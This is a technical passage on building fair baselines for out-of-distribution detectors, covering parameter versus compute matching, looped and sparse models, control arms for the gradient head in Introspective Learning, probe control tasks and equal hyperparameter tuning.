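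Networks that use the same number of operations can run at different speeds. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, compared a 48-layer vision transformer with a wider, shallower one. The deeper model looked clearly better relative to its parameter count and number of operations, but not relative to its running time, because the wider model can do more of its work in parallel.

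Memory matters most for post-hoc detectors, which may train no parameters but still store a lot of data. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) proposes a detector that keeps one average feature direction for each class. The Mahalanobis score keeps the class means and a covariance matrix, and a nearest-neighbour detector keeps the features of every training image. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 1.28 million images, these methods need the following storage.

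| What the detector stores | Calculation | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per class | 1,000 × 2,048 | 2.0 million |
| Class means and covariance | 1,000 × 2,048 + 2,048² | 6.2 million |
| Features of all training images | 1,280,000 × 2,048 | 2.6 billion |

The network itself has about 25.6 million parameters, so the nearest-neighbour detector stores roughly 100 times as many numbers as the classifier. At four bytes each, the stored numbers take up 10.5 GB. But the running time may barely change. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) found that a nearest-neighbour detector had less than 5% overhead compared with the energy score on a subset of ImageNet.

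A matched comparison should also account for extra training data. In experiments with the image dataset *ICONIC-444* (2026), cutting the training data lowered both classification accuracy and OOD detection, most sharply for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Data can also matter more than size for a detector fitted on OOD examples. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* splits such a detector's gain into a part that carries over to a different OOD dataset and a part that does not, and finds that parameter count affects the split far less than the material the detector works with. If a structure trains on artificial outliers, its baseline should therefore train on them too.

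### Equal on one count, far apart on another

Sharing weights between layers can cut a model's parameter count with little change in the number of operations. Schwethelm and colleagues trained models that all execute 20 layers: two at the start, 16 in the middle and two at the end. The looped versions replace the 16 middle layers with 8, 4 or 2 layers that run 2, 4 or 8 times, respectively. At equal width, they have up to two thirds fewer parameters than the ordinary model, but their operations per word fragment stay within 7% of its count. The table gives the counts at one width and the extra loss, or prediction error, at the best size for each training budget.

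| Middle layers × runs | Parameters | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 1 | 98.3 million | none |
| 8 × 2 | 59.8 million | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 × 4 | 40.2 million | 0.05–0.08 |
| 2 × 8 | 30.3 million | 0.09–0.12 |

They summarise the value of repetition with an effective parameter count, N_once + r^0.46 × N_rec, where N_once is the number of parameters used once and N_rec the number used r times. Running a block four times is therefore equivalent to having about 4^0.46 = 1.9 distinct blocks, but takes the computation of four. The penalty may be smaller for images, since *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) finds that weight sharing works better for vision tasks than for language at matched computation.

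Repeated forward passes have a similar effect in detectors. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 11.17 million parameters and needs 0.56 billion multiply-adds per image. BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights, has 11.21 million parameters but needs 2.22 billion multiply-adds. An ordinary ensemble of four separate networks has 44.70 million parameters and also needs 2.22 billion multiply-adds. BatchEnsemble therefore nearly matches the single network in parameters and matches the full ensemble in computation.

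Changing a vision transformer's patch size can move its parameter count and its computation in opposite directions. The model applies the same weights to every patch, so cutting an image into fewer, larger patches reduces computation. In the comparison by Dehghani and colleagues, a version with 8-pixel patches had 86.5 million parameters and needed 78.54 billion operations per image. The version with 64-pixel patches had 95.3 million parameters, 10% more because its first layer reads larger patches, but needed only 0.93 billion operations.

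Sparse experts allow the opposite trade, adding parameters at little cost in operations. *SMELT* (2026) uses them to compare looped and ordinary language models on several counts at once. One of its ordinary models has 12 layers of width 1,280, with 192 experts in each layer. It has about 200 million active parameters but 3.87 billion in total. The looped version is built in three steps:

- Running the middle six layers twice raises the number of executed layers from 12 to 18, which multiplies the operations by 1.5.
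- Narrowing the layers to 1,056 multiplies the cost of each by (1,056/1,280)² = 0.68, which brings the operations back to about 1.02 times the original.
- The narrower layers also hold fewer parameters, so the number of experts rises from 192 to 288 to restore the total.

The looped and ordinary models differed by 2.9% in operations and 0.4% in parameters. The looped model reached a loss of 1.8517, compared with 1.8735 for the ordinary one, and looped models also had the lower loss at every other size tested. *SMELT* matched both operations and parameters, whereas Schwethelm and colleagues matched operations but not parameters and found that looping did worse. The two studies also differ in architecture, so matching parameters may not fully explain the different results. The distinction between total and active parameters also applies to language-model safety monitors, one of which adds experts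 with 1.59 billion parameters.

### The arithmetic of widening

The usual way to give a plain convolutional network more parameters is to widen it. A convolution with k × k filters has

weights = k² × input channels × output channels

if we ignore the small bias terms. Multiplying every width by r multiplies both channel counts, so the weights grow by r². To absorb 10% more parameters, r must be √1.1 ≈ 1.049, which turns 64 channels into 67. A 3 × 3 layer then grows from 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights to 9 × 67 × 67 = 40,401. That is 9.6% more rather than 10%, because channels come in whole numbers.

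The first and last layers do not follow the rule. The first always takes three colour channels as input and the last always outputs the same number of classes, so their parameter counts grow only by a factor of r. The safest approach is to build the widened network, count its parameters, and adjust one or two widths until the total is right.

Widening a network by a factor of r multiplies the weights in each layer by r², except in the first and last layers. A network of double width therefore has as many parameters as four copies of the original. It also uses as many operations, because the number of operations in a convolution is its weights times the number of image positions. Laurent and colleagues use the same arithmetic in reverse to fit an ensemble into the size of one network. Four networks with 32 channels have a total of 4 × 9 × 32 × 32 = 36,864 weights per 3 × 3 layer, the same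 as one network with 64 channels.

An added head is harder to match on both parameters and computation. A fully connected head uses each weight once per image, but a convolution uses each weight at many positions. The ResNet-18 above performs about 50 multiply-adds per parameter. A fully connected head with 1.1 million weights would add 10% to the network's parameters but only 0.2% to its operations. A plain network widened to the same parameter count would need about 10% more operations.

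The choice of what to match can then change the conclusion. In the earlier example, the base network scored 80 AUROC, the parameter-matched baseline 83 and the structured network 84. If the structure were such a head, matching operations would barely widen the base network, and the structure would appear to add nearly four points instead of one.

### Which claim each match tests

| Held equal | Claim tested |
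|---|---|
| Total parameters | The structure uses the same storage better than a larger plain network does |
| Operations or time per input | The structure uses the same running cost better |
| Training computation | The structure uses the same training budget better |
| ID accuracy | The structure improves detection by more than its accuracy would explain |

Matching parameters suits a detector that must fit on a small device, and matching computation suits one that must keep up with a camera. Matching computation is essential if a detector gains its advantage from repeated passes. For example, a detector that scores four altered copies of each image and averages the results adds no parameters, so its parameter-matched baseline is the base network, which uses a quarter of the computation. A plain network of double width is a fairer baseline because it uses about four times as much computation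 as the base network.

Matching the number of operations can also produce a weak baseline. Dehghani and colleagues describe a comparison between the language model BERT and Perceiver IO, which saves computation by shortening its input. To match the operations, Perceiver IO's developers shrank BERT to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while their own model had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Perceiver IO may have done better because the baseline was too small for the task. Where no single match is fair, Dehghani and colleagues recommend showing several.

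For a small added head, matching parameters is usually the more demanding test because it also gives the baseline extra operations. If the head still performs better, extra computation per image cannot explain the advantage. A head that performs worse may still be the better choice for someone who cares only about speed.

### Why matching on accuracy can hide an effect

A researcher can match on accuracy by enlarging or retraining the plain network until it classifies familiar inputs as well as the structured one. Accuracy and detection often improve together, so a difference in accuracy could explain a difference in detection. But if the structure raised accuracy, matching removes the part of the structure's benefit that came through accuracy.

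The size of that part depends on the detection score. Suppose a structure raises accuracy from 76% to 85% but doesn't change the AUROCs that Krumpl and colleagues measured separately for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. Weighting these two AUROCs by accuracy, as before, gives the following gains.

| Score | AUROC, correct images | AUROC, incorrect images | Gain from accuracy alone |
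|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 2.1 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13 | 83.96 | 0.5 points |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 0.0 points |

An accuracy-matched baseline would get the same gain from its own higher accuracy, so subtracting its score would remove 2.1 points of the structure's benefit with MSP and almost nothing with GRAM. Removing that benefit is appropriate if the claim is that the structure helps detection beyond improving classification, but not if the question is whether adding the structure makes the detector better, since the structure caused the 2.1-point gain.

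The opposite error is possible when a structure lowers accuracy, for example because its training goal competes with classification. The researcher then has to weaken the plain network to match accuracy, perhaps by stopping its training early, which may also worsen its detection. The structure could detect better than the weakened network but worse than the original one.

Matching accuracy also doesn't control for how the baseline reached it. Krumpl and colleagues studied 56 networks of the same size, and some gained accuracy through training recipes that ruined particular detectors. Matching accuracy is therefore most useful as a second comparison, alongside one that matches parameters or operations under the same training recipe.

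### The objection to parameter count

Parameter-matched comparisons are meant to separate the effect of a network's structure from the effect of its capacity, but parameter count is a poor measure of capacity. Dehghani and colleagues call it the most problematic of the common measures and say it is wrong to use it as a proxy for capacity when architectures differ substantially. In *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib therefore distinguish capacity, which they tie to size, from expressivity, which is how depth, width and layer type affect the functions a network can represent. Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ in expressivity.

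One alternative is to count only the directions in parameter space that the data determine. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, use the effective dimensionality

N_eff = Σ_i λ_i / (λ_i + z)

Each λ_i measures how sharply the training loss curves along one direction, and z is a positive constant that sets how much curvature counts as large. A sharply curved direction adds almost 1 to the sum, and a nearly flat one adds almost 0. With z = 1, three directions with curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01 give 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.01 = 1.91, so this three-parameter model has an effective dimensionality of about 2.

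Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, propose a related measure based on how a model responds to the number of training samples. For many deep networks, the measure was a tiny fraction of the parameter count. It can also be computed for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no trained parameters. When they plotted test loss against this measure, double descent disappeared, which suggests that the peak in error at certain model sizes comes partly from plotting error against parameter count.

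These measures support the objection, but they are awkward to match. They depend on the trained model and its data, so a researcher cannot fix them before training. A structure may also work partly by changing them, in which case matching on them could hide its effect, just as matching on accuracy could.

The objection is also weaker for the typical detection paper than for a comparison of unrelated architectures. Dehghani and colleagues note that most measures of size and computation rise together within one model family. A base network and its slightly wider version belong to the same family, so parameter count is a reasonable guide to how much larger the wider one is. The hard part is deciding which plain network is equivalent to the structured one.

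### Curves over several sizes

Training the plain network at several sizes makes the choice of what to match less important. Suppose the structured network has 12 million parameters and scores 84 AUROC, and consider two possible results for the plain network.

| Plain network | 10 million | 12 million | 16 million | 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 80 | 83 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| Keeps improving | 80 | 83 | 84 | 85 |

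If the plain network levels off, it stays below 84 throughout the range. The network with the structure then scores higher whether the baseline has 12 million or 20 million parameters, so the choice between those sizes matters little. If the plain network keeps improving, it reaches 84 with 16 million parameters, so the structure raises the score about as much as 4 million extra parameters would. A reader can then compare the operations, memory or time that those parameters require with what the structure requires.

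Plotting curves does not entirely solve the problem. When Dehghani and colleagues plotted ordinary transformers against ones that share weights across layers, the ranking still reversed when the measure of cost changed from parameters to operations. They therefore recommend plotting results against every available measure of cost. If the structured network is ahead on all of them, the objection to using parameter count is much weaker.

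*ArchSpace* applies this approach to language models. Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons at a single small size make it hard to tell whether an improvement holds at larger scales. Their platform compares a new architecture with a baseline at five training budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and fits a curve to the lowest loss each can reach. They measure model size in training operations per word fragment instead of parameters. Parameter counts can differ noticeably even between similar designs. Two of their models, based on the Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 architectures, both have 24 layers and the same width, but one has 1.21 billion parameters and the other 1.00 billion.

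The platform offers three levels of effort:

- The cheapest setting trains one model per budget and reuses the baseline's best size and training settings, for five runs in total.
- The second tries four to six model sizes at each budget, which takes 20 to 30 runs.
- The third also tunes the learning rate and batch size for each model. With the suggested 4 × 4 grid, that comes to 320 to 480 runs.

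The cheapest setting is reasonable for a small change to the baseline, but it could underrate an architecture that needs different training settings.

When the training budget is fixed, a larger model trains on less data, which also matters for OOD detection. At 10^18 operations, a Qwen3.5 model with 93 million parameters trained on 1.48 billion word fragments and reached a loss of 3.47. One with 736 million parameters trained on only 194 million fragments and reached a worse loss of 3.73. At 10^20 operations, the 736-million-parameter model did better than the 93-million-parameter one, with a loss of 2.73, and even a model with 202 million parameters reached only 2.90. Comparing models only at the smallest budget would have suggested that larger models perform worse.

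*ArchSpace* measures how well models predict text, so its results cannot be applied directly to OOD detection. Loss does not even rank models reliably on other language tasks. When *SMELT* varied how many layers to loop, the version with the lowest loss, 1.8517, scored 29.68 on a set of benchmarks, while one with a loss of 1.8544 scored 31.78. Each version was trained only once, so part of that gap may be noise. A detection study can use the same design but needs to measure AUROC or FPR95 at every size. For most image classifiers, three or four widths of the plain network and two of the structured one would be far more informative than a single matched pair.

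## Building the control for an added head or module

The parameter count sets the size of the control, but the researcher still has to decide where the extra parameters go. The options are to widen the base network, add an ordinary second head, or use a copy of the detection structure without its key feature. Each option tests a different explanation for a gain in OOD detection.

### Introspective Learning, a head that reads gradients

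The added head in *Introspective Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) shows why the choice matters. An ordinary classifier first labels the image. The method then computes the gradients of a loss with respect to the weights in the classifier's last layer, treating every class as the right answer at once. A second network, the head, takes these gradients as input and predicts the class again. MSP or another score then uses the head's logits instead of the classifier's.

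In the ResNet-18 experiments, the classifier had 64 final features and 10 classes, so the head received 64 × 10 = 640 gradients. Ignoring biases, its three layers had

640 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 223,000 weights.

The paper reports these AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. ODIN is a variant of MSP that divides the logits by a high temperature.

| OOD images | MSP, classifier | MSP, head | ODIN, classifier | ODIN, head |
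|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 88.56 | 97.79 | 84.91 | 91.90 |
| House numbers | 89.39 | 91.20 | 83.52 | 91.07 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 89.39 | 91.30 | 91.06 | 90.95 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 96.07 | 95.73 | 98.74 | 95.87 |

The largest gain, 9.23 points, is on textures with MSP, and it could come from the extra weights, the gradients, or the second round of training. The ODIN columns have the further problem that the two arms used different scores, since the classifier's logits were divided by 1,000 and the head's were not.

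The paper's appendix understates how much the head adds. It lists 1.8 × 10⁹ parameters for ResNet-18, which would make the head an addition of about 0.01%, but 1.8 × 10⁹ is the number of operations per image. PyTorch lists 11,689,512 parameters and 1.81 billion operations for the standard ResNet-18, so the head adds about 2%.

Even 2% may be far too low for the network in the experiments. A standard ResNet-18, such as Hugging Face's *resnet18.a1 in1k*, ends in 512 channels, whereas this one had 64 features. If every layer had an eighth of the standard width, the classifier would have only about 175,000 parameters, fewer than the head. There are other ways to end up with 64 features, and the paper does not give the parameter count, so anyone building a matched baseline would need to count the weights in the code.

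The experiment in the OOD table follows a training recipe for DenseNet instead of ResNet-18, and the paper doesn't give its head size. The worked example below uses the ResNet-18 head, but a control for the 97.79 result would need the DenseNet head's dimensions.

### Four comparison arms

| Comparison arm | What the researcher builds | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Larger base network | A wider or deeper classifier without the head | Any classifier of that total size would detect as well |
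| Generic head | An ordinary head of equal size on the same features | Any head of that size would do |
| Disabled structure | The same module without the feature said to make it useful | The module helps for some other reason |
| Smaller structured model | The module on a narrower base network, with the original total | The gain depends on a larger total |

**Larger base network.** How much this control widens the network depends heavily on the true size of the classifier. Because the number of weights grows with the square of the width, adding 223,000 weights to a standard ResNet-18 widens its last layers from 512 channels to about 517. Adding them to a classifier with 175,000 parameters widens it from 64 channels to about 97. The first change would probably make no visible difference to detection, but the second could.

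A researcher can add layers instead of channels. If a new layer is initialized to the identity, it passes its input through unchanged, so the deeper network starts with the same outputs as the original. Without this initialization, the control may do badly only because the new layer made training harder.

The **generic-head** arm keeps the classifier frozen and trains an ordinary head on its 64 features. Layers of 64 × 450, 450 × 422 and 422 × 10 have 222,920 weights, 80 fewer than the gradient head. If the generic head detects textures as well as the gradient head does, the gradients are unnecessary. If it does worse, head size alone cannot explain the gain, although the two heads still receive different inputs.

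**Disabled structure.** The researcher keeps the module and all its parameters but breaks the one property that the paper credits for the improvement. This control is the closest match of the four, but also the easiest to get wrong, because the change can remove useful information unrelated to the claim.

**Smaller structured model.** Keeping the gradient head and narrowing a standard ResNet-18 by about 1% restores the original parameter count. This is impossible with the 175,000-parameter classifier unless the researcher first shrinks the head, which alone has more parameters than that. A single 640 × 10 layer has 6,400 weights, and narrowing the classifier from 64 channels to 63 roughly makes room for it. If the smaller model still beats the original classifier, the method is useful even at a fixed size. If it loses, the classifier may have become too small, so a loss is weaker evidence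 about the structure.

### What the gradients contain

To disable the gradients properly, a researcher has to know what they hold. Each logit f_k is a weighted sum of the features h_i, plus a constant. The loss in the main experiments is the average squared difference between the logits and a fixed target M, the average largest logit on the training images. With K classes, the gradient for the weight that connects feature i to class k is

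g_ik = (2/K) · h_i · (f_k − M)

Each gradient is a feature multiplied by a term from the output. With two features (2, 1), two logits (9, 1) and M = 10, the four products are −2, −18, −1 and −9, before multiplying by 2/K. This calculation doesn't need backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients.

Because the logits are computed from the 64 features, the 640 gradients contain no information about the image that the features lack. The gradients may still make that information easier to use, because a single layer on the gradients can use products of features, while a single layer on the features can only take weighted sums of them. Any advantage of the gradient head might come from the products alone.

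Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, used the same kind of decomposition to test an earlier claim. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, had introduced GradNorm, which measures the size of the last layer's gradients and improved on previous detectors. At a temperature of 1, its score equals

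(Σ_i |h_i|) · Σ_k |1/K − p_k|

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k. The first factor is the size of the features, and the second measures how far the prediction is from treating all classes as equally likely.

Igoe and colleagues then compared GradNorm with scores that use the same ingredients but no gradients. Over six pairs of small image datasets, GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 90.6 and its second factor alone averaged 93.5. On ImageNet, GradNorm reached 86.4 and the second factor alone only 81.6, but feature size multiplied by energy, which also uses no gradients, reached 87.9. The results varied widely between the small datasets, so the first comparison is weaker evidence than the ImageNet one.

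*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) argues the opposite. It found that gradient sizes separated ID from OOD inputs, while the sizes of activations, the values inside each layer, overlapped throughout the network. This is weak evidence that gradients hold extra information, because two sets of activations can have the same size but different patterns, which a trained head could use. Gradients from earlier layers might also add something that the last layer lacks, but GradNorm did slightly worse in Igoe and colleagues' small-dataset tests when it used every layer (89.2 compared with 90.6).

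### Disabling the gradients without destroying the input

The crudest way to disable the gradient head is to give each image the gradients of another image. Inputs and labels would then no longer match, and the head could not learn to classify at all. Almost any method would beat that control. A fairer one leaves the features intact and breaks only the comparison between classes, which Prabhushankar and AlRegib credit for the gain. There are several ways to try this:

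- **Shuffled inputs:** multiply each image's features by the output terms of a different image. The head still receives 640 numbers that reflect the right features, but the class comparison belongs to the wrong image.
- **Random projections:** replace the gradients with 640 random weighted sums of the 64 features.
- **Frozen random weights:** compute the gradients through a last layer with random weights that never train. The head then receives h_i · (u_k − M), where u_k is a random weighted sum of the features instead of a class logit.

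Random projections preserve the head's parameter count but not its capacity. The head keeps all 223,000 weights, but its 640 inputs are weighted sums of the same 64 features, so they contain only 64 independent numbers. The 192,000 weights in the head's first layer can therefore compute only what 64 × 300 = 19,200 weights could.

Frozen random weights avoid this problem because the head still receives products of features. The weights need to be scaled so that u_k varies about as much as the real logits. If this control detects OOD inputs as well as the original method, the benefit comes from the products and the head and does not require the learned classes in the last layer. Shuffling isolates this effect less well because it also adds noise to every input.

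### Position, inputs and training signal

Two heads with equal parameter counts can still differ in ways that affect detection, such as whether training them changes the classifier's features. The gradient head sits after a frozen classifier, so it cannot change those features. A generic head trained together with the classifier can, so adding it is a different intervention. The comparison is cleaner if both heads use the same frozen classifier, which also removes variation between classifier training runs.

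The generic head should also receive the same inputs as the module, processed in the same way. Prabhushankar and AlRegib rescale the gradients to lie between −1 and 1, so a generic head should receive features rescaled to that range. If the module uses logits or features from several layers, the generic head should use them too. Otherwise the module may perform better because of its inputs rather than its architecture.

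The training signal covers the labels, the data, the loss and the length of training. The gradient head trains for 200 epochs after the classifier has finished its own 200. It also has a stronger penalty on large weights (weight decay of 0.005, compared with 0.0005 for the classifier). Training length and weight decay can both change how confident the predictions are, and MSP depends on confidence.

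The head's activation function may matter for the same reason. Its hidden layers use sigmoids, which keep every hidden value between 0 and 1, so an unusual image with very large features cannot push the head's logits beyond a fixed limit. This limit might improve detection independently of gradients, particularly on textures, though the paper does not test it. A generic head with a different activation function could not rule this out.

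The second stage can also introduce extra data. In one experiment, Prabhushankar and AlRegib trained the classifier on 40,000 images and the head on another 10,000. The head was more accurate until about epoch 60, when the classifier caught up. But the full system had learned from 50,000 labelled images and the classifier from only 40,000, so the early lead is not evidence that gradients helped.

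### The controls in the paper's appendix

Prabhushankar and AlRegib asked whether the extra parameters caused their gains, and their appendix has more controls than most papers of this kind. The table gives the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, to the CIFAR-10 test images. The original classifier scored 67.89%.

| Head input | Layers | Weights | Accuracy (%) |
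|---|---|---|---|
| 64 features | 1 | 640 | 67.86 |
| 64 features | 3 | 2,720 | 63.61 |
| 64 features | 4 | 6,200 | 66.85 |
| 64 features | 3 | 166,400 | 64.78 |
| 640 gradients | 1 | 6,400 | 71.00 |
| 640 gradients | 2 | 65,000 | 71.57 |
| 640 gradients | 3 | 223,000 | 71.40 |

The first row controls for second-stage training. Retraining the last layer on the same features left accuracy unchanged, so another 200 epochs alone do not explain the gain. The gradient rows are good evidence that head size does not explain it either. A head with 6,400 weights achieved nearly all of the improvement, and one with 35 times as many added only 0.4 points. Gradients also did better than features without any trained head, with a nearest-neighbour classifier scoring 68.76% on gradients and 66.31% on features.

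The generic heads are less convincing controls because all three did worse than the single retrained layer, which suggests that they trained poorly. Their weight decay of 0.005 is a likely reason. In the appendix, a four-layer gradient head scored only 66.1% at that setting but above 70% at 0.0005, and the paper doesn't report trying the lower setting for the generic heads. Part of the gap between features and gradients may therefore come from tuning.

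In a further control on VGG-16, the gradient head scored 73.79% and a classifier with larger final layers scored 62.43%. However, based on the listed dimensions, the gradient head had about 5.2 million weights and the enlarged layers about 0.8 million, so their sizes were not matched. The enlarged classifier also scored well below the original VGG-16, which reached 68.96%, and this again points to a training problem.

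The paper's most revealing comparison works as a size control, though the paper does not present it as one. SimCLR trains a network without labels by having it match altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10C, a SimCLR network scored 70.28% on its own, 72.79% with an ordinary two-layer head trained on labels, and 73.32% with a gradient head. The ordinary head therefore accounts for 2.51 points of the 3.04-point gain, and the gradient stage for 0.53. The gradient stage also added less than a point on three larger networks. Prabhushankar and AlRegib suggest that their method works less well on features learned without labels, so this split may not hold for ordinary classifiers.

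These controls show that gradients probably help to classify distorted images, at least with an ordinary ResNet-18, and that a large head is not required. None of them measured OOD detection, so they don't explain why AUROC on textures rose by 9.23 points. Better classification of ID images is an unlikely cause, since the ResNet-18 scored 91.02% on the undistorted CIFAR-10 test set without the gradient head and 90.93% with it. The same set of heads still needs to be scored by AUROC.

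### Separating head size, gradients and second-stage training

Five arms would be enough to separate the main explanations for the OOD gain. Each row below differs from the previous one in one main way.

| Arm | Head input | Trained weights in the head | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | none | none | starting point |
| Retrained last layer | 64 features | 640 | second-stage training |
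| Generic head | 64 features | 222,920 | head size and depth |
| Random-gradient head | 640 products from random weights | 223,000 | multiplied inputs |
| Gradient head | 640 gradients | 223,000 | learned class comparisons |

All the arms should share one frozen classifier, the same training images and the same number of second-stage epochs. The multi-layer heads should all use sigmoids. Each arm needs its own weight-decay search with the same number of trials, because the appendix shows that weight decay can change accuracy by about four points. Every arm should use MSP at a temperature of 1 as the detection score. These runs take little compute, since the researcher can extract the classifier's features once and reuse them for every head.

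If the generic head also reaches an AUROC of about 97 on textures, the gradients are unnecessary for that result, even if they help classification. If the generic head stays near 89 and the random-gradient head reaches 97, products of features explain the gain. The learned class comparisons have good support as an explanation only if the full gradient head clearly beats the random-gradient head.

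Two more arms, a classifier widened by 223,000 weights and a narrower classifier with a gradient head, control for the model's total size. Both require training new classifiers, so it makes sense to run them after the head comparisons, which take less compute, have shown a difference.

### Control tasks for probes

Language model researchers ran into the same problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal features. If a probe can predict a word's part of speech from those features, the network may have learned grammar, or the probe may have learned the task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for the latter by changing the labels rather than the probe.

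Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be a verb, for example. The tags don't follow grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. The features came from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
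|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags. The random tags show that the 1,000-unit probe could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and greatly reduced its ability to memorise. Dropout, which regularises a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

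Hewitt and Liang also ran a control that passed ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained network with frozen random weights. The larger probe still scored 97.1%, compared with 97.3% on the trained features, so its accuracy provided almost no evidence of what ELMo had learned from context.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining a model's internal workings, presents control tasks as a check on probe capacity. The random labels in a control task must follow a pattern that also appears in the test data. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control shuffled labels between whole sequences, and the probes scored no better than a baseline that used only the position. Such a control can reveal a leak between training and test data, but it cannot show how well a probe memorises a repeated pattern.

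*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly, and earlier states succeed more often. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, which tests whether a probe can succeed by recognising position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position. At the layers in the main analysis, all 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 28.4 AUROC points for one model and 26.3 for another.

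Researchers could run a similar test on an OOD detector that trains on labelled outliers. They would assign whole image classes at random to "ID" or "OOD", train the detector on some images from each class, and test it on other images from the same classes. If it separates these random groups almost as well as the real ones, its high AUROC may come from recognising particular classes. The test suits Introspective Learning less well, because its head never trains on an OOD label.

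A high score on a control task can come from the features rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts part-of-speech tags by prompting a language model, and the method reached 74.48% on random tags. By selectivity, it would have been the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that features cannot contribute to a random task. Features usually contain word identity, which is what the control task tests. Selectivity is therefore best for comparing heads on the same features.

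### TokAudit and matches that did not last

Researchers can match parameter counts before training starts, but not accuracy, training error or other results of training, and an apparent match in these results may disappear with more runs. *TokAudit* (Guo and Chend, 2026) gives an unusually open account of this in a study of tokenizers for time series, which turn measurements into a limited set of codes. Using more codes reduces reconstruction error, but the improvement may come from copying noise. Guo and Chend hold the underlying signal fixed, add fresh noise many times, and calculate how much of the improvement reflects signal and how much reflects noise.

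They also ran two of the controls described above. Widening one type of tokenizer to match the parameter count of another changed its usefulness for prediction by 6.7% but did not change the order of the results. In a separate test, they added a 1,728-parameter filter that lets the tokenizer use earlier time steps. The filter started as the identity, and everything else started from the same weights as in the original. Adding the filter had no detectable effect on the share of the improvement due to noise.

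The matching problem arose in a comparison that needed two versions of a tokenizer with similar reconstruction gains and similar use of the available codes, differing only in the share due to noise.

| | Tolerance | 3 initialisations | 10 initialisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in reconstruction gain | 10% | 5.3% | 20.2% |
| Difference in code use | 0.05 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.091 bits |
| Individual pairs that matched | | 1 of 3 | 1 of 10 |

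The averages were within both tolerances with three random initialisations but outside both with ten, and Guo and Chend called the study inconclusive. The last row shows that even with three initialisations, only one pair matched individually, and the differences happened to cancel in the average. The tolerances were also exploratory, chosen when some of the results were already visible.

In their next attempt, they fixed the tolerances before the main runs. They chose the strength of an extra training term in a separate pilot, looking only at how well the two versions matched, not at the noise share. The match held with five initialisations, and again in a larger study with 16 new training runs per version for each of two tokenizer types. The reconstruction gains now differed by about 0.6% and 3%, and the noise share fell by 3.7 and 5.6 percentage points.

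The same order works for an OOD control that has to match on ID accuracy. The researcher first sets the tolerance, then chooses the baseline's width and training settings on validation accuracy, and checks the match for each pair of runs as well as on average. They measure AUROC on the OOD sets last, so that it can't influence the choice of baseline.

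## Running the comparison and reading the result

Tuning, the choice of checkpoint and the random seed can each change a detection score more than the architecture does. The researcher therefore needs to treat every model the same way up to the final evaluation, and estimate how much of the remaining difference could be due to chance.

### Equal tuning for every arm

Some of the clearest evidence on unequal tuning comes from optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven of them separately for language models. They found that no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, the standard choice, although earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Tuning only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made a widely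 copied AdamW recipe up to twice as fast.

A fair comparison puts equal effort into tuning both arms. Each arm gets the same number of trials, over ranges wide enough to contain its own best setting, and the winner is chosen by the same validation measure. Using identical settings in both arms isn't enough. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them.

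Extra tuning trials also give an arm more chances to score well by luck. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, had treated settings within 0.2 AUROC points of each other as tied when tuning a detector, but found that this band was narrower than the standard error on all six datasets they checked, even with ten seeds. With this much noise, an arm with 50 trials will often find a better-looking setting than an arm with 10, even if the two models are equally good.

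The larger network needs its own learning rate, because the best value can change with size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) kept most settings from a model with 124 million parameters and re-tuned the learning rate and a few others for models of up to 720 million, which is a reasonable compromise for a limited budget. If the best learning rate is at the edge of the range tested, the search should continue past that edge.

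### Choosing settings and checkpoints without the test data

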